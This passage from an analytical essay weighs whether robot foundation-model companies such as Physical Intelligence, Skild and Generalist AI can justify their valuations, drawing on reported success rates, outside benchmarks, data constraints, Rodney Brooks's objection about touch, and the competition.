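Here D is the amount of general training data, and D_c and α are constants fitted separately for each set of tasks. The error is the gap between the movement the model predicts and the one recorded. Under this law, every doubling of the data reduces the error by the same percentage, which makes progress predictable but could also make it expensive. If α were 0.2, for example, each doubling would cut the error by 13%, and halving the error would take 32 times as much data. Starting from half a million hours, that would be 16 million hours. Generalist AI was collecting about 10,000 hours a week in late 2025, and at that pace it would need about 30 years.

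A smaller prediction error doesn't always mean a more useful robot, so Generalist AI also compared its models on real robots, with testers who did not know which model was running. More general training raised the success rate. The best results, up to 99% on some tasks, also required more than 550 hours of data on the tasks themselves, which would be far too much to collect for every new customer.

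GEN-1, released in April 2026, reduced that requirement to about one hour of robot data per task. According to Generalist AI's *GEN-1*, it succeeded 99% of the time on average, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without general training. Those averages match the results for just three tasks:

| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
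| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The company chose the tasks and ran the tests, and it says other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. But the improvement over five months is large, and the long runs without human help are harder to dismiss. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row and packed 1,800 blocks. If it failed on 1% of blocks, a run of 1,800 would be practically impossible, so its failure rate on the easiest work must be well below that.

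Whether a 99% success rate is good enough depends on the consequences of a failure. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, or almost 300 an hour, so at 99% it would fail about three times an hour. If a worker needs a minute to fix each failure, one person could in principle look after twenty robots. In a car plant, where one bad part can stop the line, three failures an hour would be unacceptable.

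The next model, GEN-1.5, learned tasks faster but did them less reliably. After researchers showed it a single 3-to-12-second recording of someone doing a new task, it succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks, such as opening jars and zips. Brief training on five minutes of data per task raised that to 83%. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes these tasks as simple and short. Learning a task in seconds would remove much of the programming that makes factory robots expensive to install, but a customer would still need extra training to raise the success rate from 59% to 99%.

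Skild reports a similar pattern. Its S1 model, launched in August 2026, learns a task from one video of a person doing it, even if the task lasts more than ten minutes. Skild reports a success rate of 96% on tasks in the model's training data and 66% on new ones. It tested S1 in Nvidia's Houston factory and plans to put it to work by 2027, according to *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* (Crow, 2026). Most of the revenue Skild reported in September therefore probably comes from earlier software.

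Physical Intelligence's April 2026 model, π0.7, gives the best evidence that skills can move from one kind of robot to another. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues had a robot with no laundry training fold a T-shirt, using what the model had learned on other machines. It matched expert operators controlling the same robot remotely on their first try. The model also worked an espresso machine without special training, about as well as models trained specifically for such tasks. First attempts by remote control are a low standard compared with a person folding by hand, but a company selling one model for every machine most needs to show that skills transfer between robots.

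### Customers' sites and outside tests

Physical Intelligence's partners have used its models in paid work. At one of Ultra's warehouse customers, an earlier model, π0.6, packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, as it is in Weave's figures, remote staff controlled the robot for about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift. That is probably cheap enough to be useful, although the remote staff add to the customer's cost.

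On 13 October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its newest models to outside developers, who upload recordings from their own robots, adapt a model on the company's computers and run it over the internet. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes early partners using the service for jobs such as loading trucks with an autonomous wheel loader. The start-up Almond had a robot smoothing the edges of metal parts after four days of work with it. Some partners had network problems, which matter more for a moving machine than for a chatbot.

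These are all companies' own accounts of their successes. Outside tests are scarcer and less favorable. When researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried a version of Physical Intelligence's first model on their own robot in 2025, it succeeded roughly 20% to 50% of the time on simple tasks without further training. On RoboLab-120, Nvidia's benchmark of simulated tasks, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model completed 28.0% of 1,200 attempts, according to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026). Runway's own model scored highest in that comparison, at 46.2%.

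These results aren't directly comparable with Generalist AI's 99%. The outside tests mostly measure what a model can do without training for the particular task, and π0.5 is much older than π0.7. The tests still show how far robot models are from doing whatever a customer asks, which the platform argument eventually requires. A company whose model needs an hour of data and some engineering for each task can still be a good business, but it will grow more slowly.

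### Data, hardware and installation

Language models learned from text that was already on the internet, but robot companies have to record most of their data themselves. Generalist AI's half a million hours of recordings is reportedly the largest collection of its kind. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 15 million hours, thirty times as long, to read the text OpenAI used for its GPT-3 model in 2020. The comparison is rough because an hour of video and movement holds far more information than an hour of reading, though much of it is repetitive.

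Companies are finding cheaper sources of training data. Generalist AI records people wearing low-cost devices, so it doesn't need a robot for every hour of data. Runway reports that ordinary web video works as well for general training as recordings of remotely controlled robots. If Runway is right, data will become much less scarce, which would speed up the industry but weaken any company whose main advantage is a private collection of recordings.

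The variety of robots is also a problem. A factory arm may have six joints and a humanoid more than thirty, with different sensors and motors. Activant Capital expects scaling laws to hold more reliably for one type of robot than across many. π0.7's T-shirt result is evidence against this, and Physical Intelligence found that 1 to 20 hours of data was enough to adapt its first model to a variety of tasks. But a company that supports fifty kinds of robot has to keep each one working after every update, while Tesla only has to support its own robots.

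Installation may be the most persistent obstacle. Physical Intelligence writes that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each require "an entire company". This is a good argument for sharing a model, as Physical Intelligence intends, but it also means that most customers will pay a company like Ultra, which supplies the robot, fits it into the warehouse and provides support when it stops working. Integrators already receive much of what factories spend on FANUC's arms, and robot software companies, like FANUC, could end up with a small part of the total. TMTPost's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, a Chinese trade article, reports that sellers of robot models still often have to install them on a customer's own computers, deliver project by project and take responsibility if the result fails acceptance tests.

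*The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026) reports that Skild's co-founder Abhinav Gupta expects the change to arrive one deployment at a time. A more pessimistic investors' guide from Colossus reports that American companies taking robots into new markets received $26 billion of venture funding over a decade, with little progress beyond pilots. It forecasts that robotics will develop slowly and expensively, as self-driving did. The guide predates GEN-1 and Skild's growth in 2026, which are real progress, but hundreds of robots are still closer to a large pilot than to a platform.

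Regulation will also add work. Popa reports that from 20 January 2027 the European Union's Machinery Regulation will cover machines whose behaviour changes after they are sold. A robot that learns new tasks from videos fits that description.

### Rodney Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot and once ran MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, thinks the industry is collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that people handle objects largely by touch, which video doesn't record. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and in one experiment a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to light a match, despite being able to see it. Brooks added that machine learning succeeded with speech and images only after engineers spent decades working out how to capture those signals well, and that nobody has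 done the equivalent for touch.

Generalist AI's results are the best evidence against this objection. It trained GEN-1 on recordings from devices worn by people who could feel what they were handling, so their movements reflected touch even where the data did not record it. The model can pack phones into cases and recover when a part slips. It uses grippers much simpler than a hand, which suggests that many useful jobs require less dexterity than human hands have. Companies could also add touch sensors, but would then have to collect much of the data again.

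Brooks's objection is much stronger against humanoids with five-fingered hands, and Tesla's continuing trouble with Optimus's hands is consistent with it. It applies less to Physical Intelligence, whose customers mostly use arms with simple grippers for packing, folding and scooping. But it could still limit the company's growth. If robots can do only jobs that don't depend on touch, there will be fewer robots to sell software for, and a $20 billion valuation already depends on there being millions.

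### Who else could supply the software

Google has the most experience of this strategy. It has its own robot models, the Gemini Robotics family, and can offer them cheaply because it earns money from advertising and cloud computing. Its parent, Alphabet, would also profit if Physical Intelligence succeeded, since its growth fund CapitalG led the company's $600 million round in November 2025. OpenAI, another early backer, has become a competitor and is hiring robotics engineers and reportedly developing a humanoid. Investors that build rival products can buy a small stake as cheap insurance, so their money is weaker evidence that they expect the company to win.

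Nvidia's position is most like Google's in 2008. It gives away GR00T N1, a model for humanoids, and sells the chips that robots and their developers need. It gains from every robot model that succeeds, including its rivals', so it has a reason to keep the software cheap. Runway released Praxis-1 with open weights in November 2026, so anyone can download it and use it commercially for free. Physical Intelligence has given away some of its older models but keeps the newest for its paid service. The company can charge only for the difference between its best model and the best free one. On RoboLab-120, free models have already overtaken its π0.5.

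The makers of the most valuable robots may not need an outside software supplier. Tesla and Figure train their own models, and Unitree has begun to do the same. Apple also kept its operating system to itself, but Android still reached most of the world's phones because hundreds of other makers needed an operating system. The same could happen with robots, since China alone has more than 150 humanoid makers. But many of them would hesitate to depend on an American supplier, and Chinese companies also give away capable models. Physical Intelligence's customers are more likely to be American, European and Japanese companies that make specialised machines. SoftBank, which led Skild's January funding round, has agreed to buy ABB's robotics division, which could give Skild a large robot maker as a customer.

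Covariant is an example of what can happen to a company that loses this competition. It was building a general model for warehouse robots several years before Physical Intelligence was founded. In 2024 Amazon hired its founders and licensed its technology for far less than today's valuations of robot software companies.

### What a $20 billion price implies

The reverse valuation in the first section assumed a price of $20 billion, the figure in Physical Intelligence's October talks. The table repeats the calculation for successes of different sizes, assuming a required return of 15% a year, the software multiple and a fee of $500 a month per robot. The last column allows for the same dilution as before, three later rounds of 15% each.

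| Value in ten years | Revenue needed | Paying robots needed | Implied chance | Implied chance after dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $18 billion | 2.9 million | 40% | 66% |
| $300 billion | $26 billion | 4.4 million | 27% | 44% |
| $1 trillion | $88 billion | 14.6 million | 8% | 13% |

To be worth $300 billion, a robot software company would need its software on nearly as many robots as the 4.7 million industrial robots that factories use today. That is about a quarter of the 17 million humanoids that Goldman's August 2026 sales forecast implies will be in use at the end of 2035. Customers might pay $2,000 a month per robot for software that replaces most of a worker's judgement, and at that fee 1.1 million robots would be enough. But free rival software makes such a fee hard to sustain.

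Activant Capital's own estimate is lower because it covers only what would justify current valuations. Activant estimates that, at $500 a month, robot software companies would need their software on 2.7% to 6.2% of the world's industrial robots, or roughly 135,000 to 310,000. That is achievable within several years if the models keep improving, but Skild's software is on only hundreds of robots so far.

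Skild's revenue would have to grow about 75% a year to go from $100 million to $26 billion in ten years, which is what Tesla managed between 2010 and 2020. Language-model companies have grown much faster. Investors who valued OpenAI at about $29 billion in early 2023, when its revenue the year before had been less than $30 million, made large gains. But ChatGPT already had a mass audience by then. Physical Intelligence has a few dozen partners, and every new user of its models needs a robot.

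A 10% chance of reaching $300 billion seems a reasonable, even generous, estimate for Physical Intelligence. It is double the 5% for software unicorns, to allow for the company's strong research and the unusual speed of AI companies. At 10%, a $20 billion price makes sense only if success is worth about $800 billion, or $1.3 trillion after dilution. Someone could accept those numbers if they believed that robots will eventually do a large part of the world's physical work and that one company will supply most of their software, but the second belief is weaker.

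Similarly, if there is room for only one company worth $300 billion in ten years, the valuations of Physical Intelligence ($20 billion), Skild ($14 billion) and Generalist AI ($2 billion) imply a combined 49% chance that it will be one of these three specialists, or 79% after dilution. That leaves little probability for Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, the robot makers' own software, or a market in which good models are so common that nobody earns much from them.
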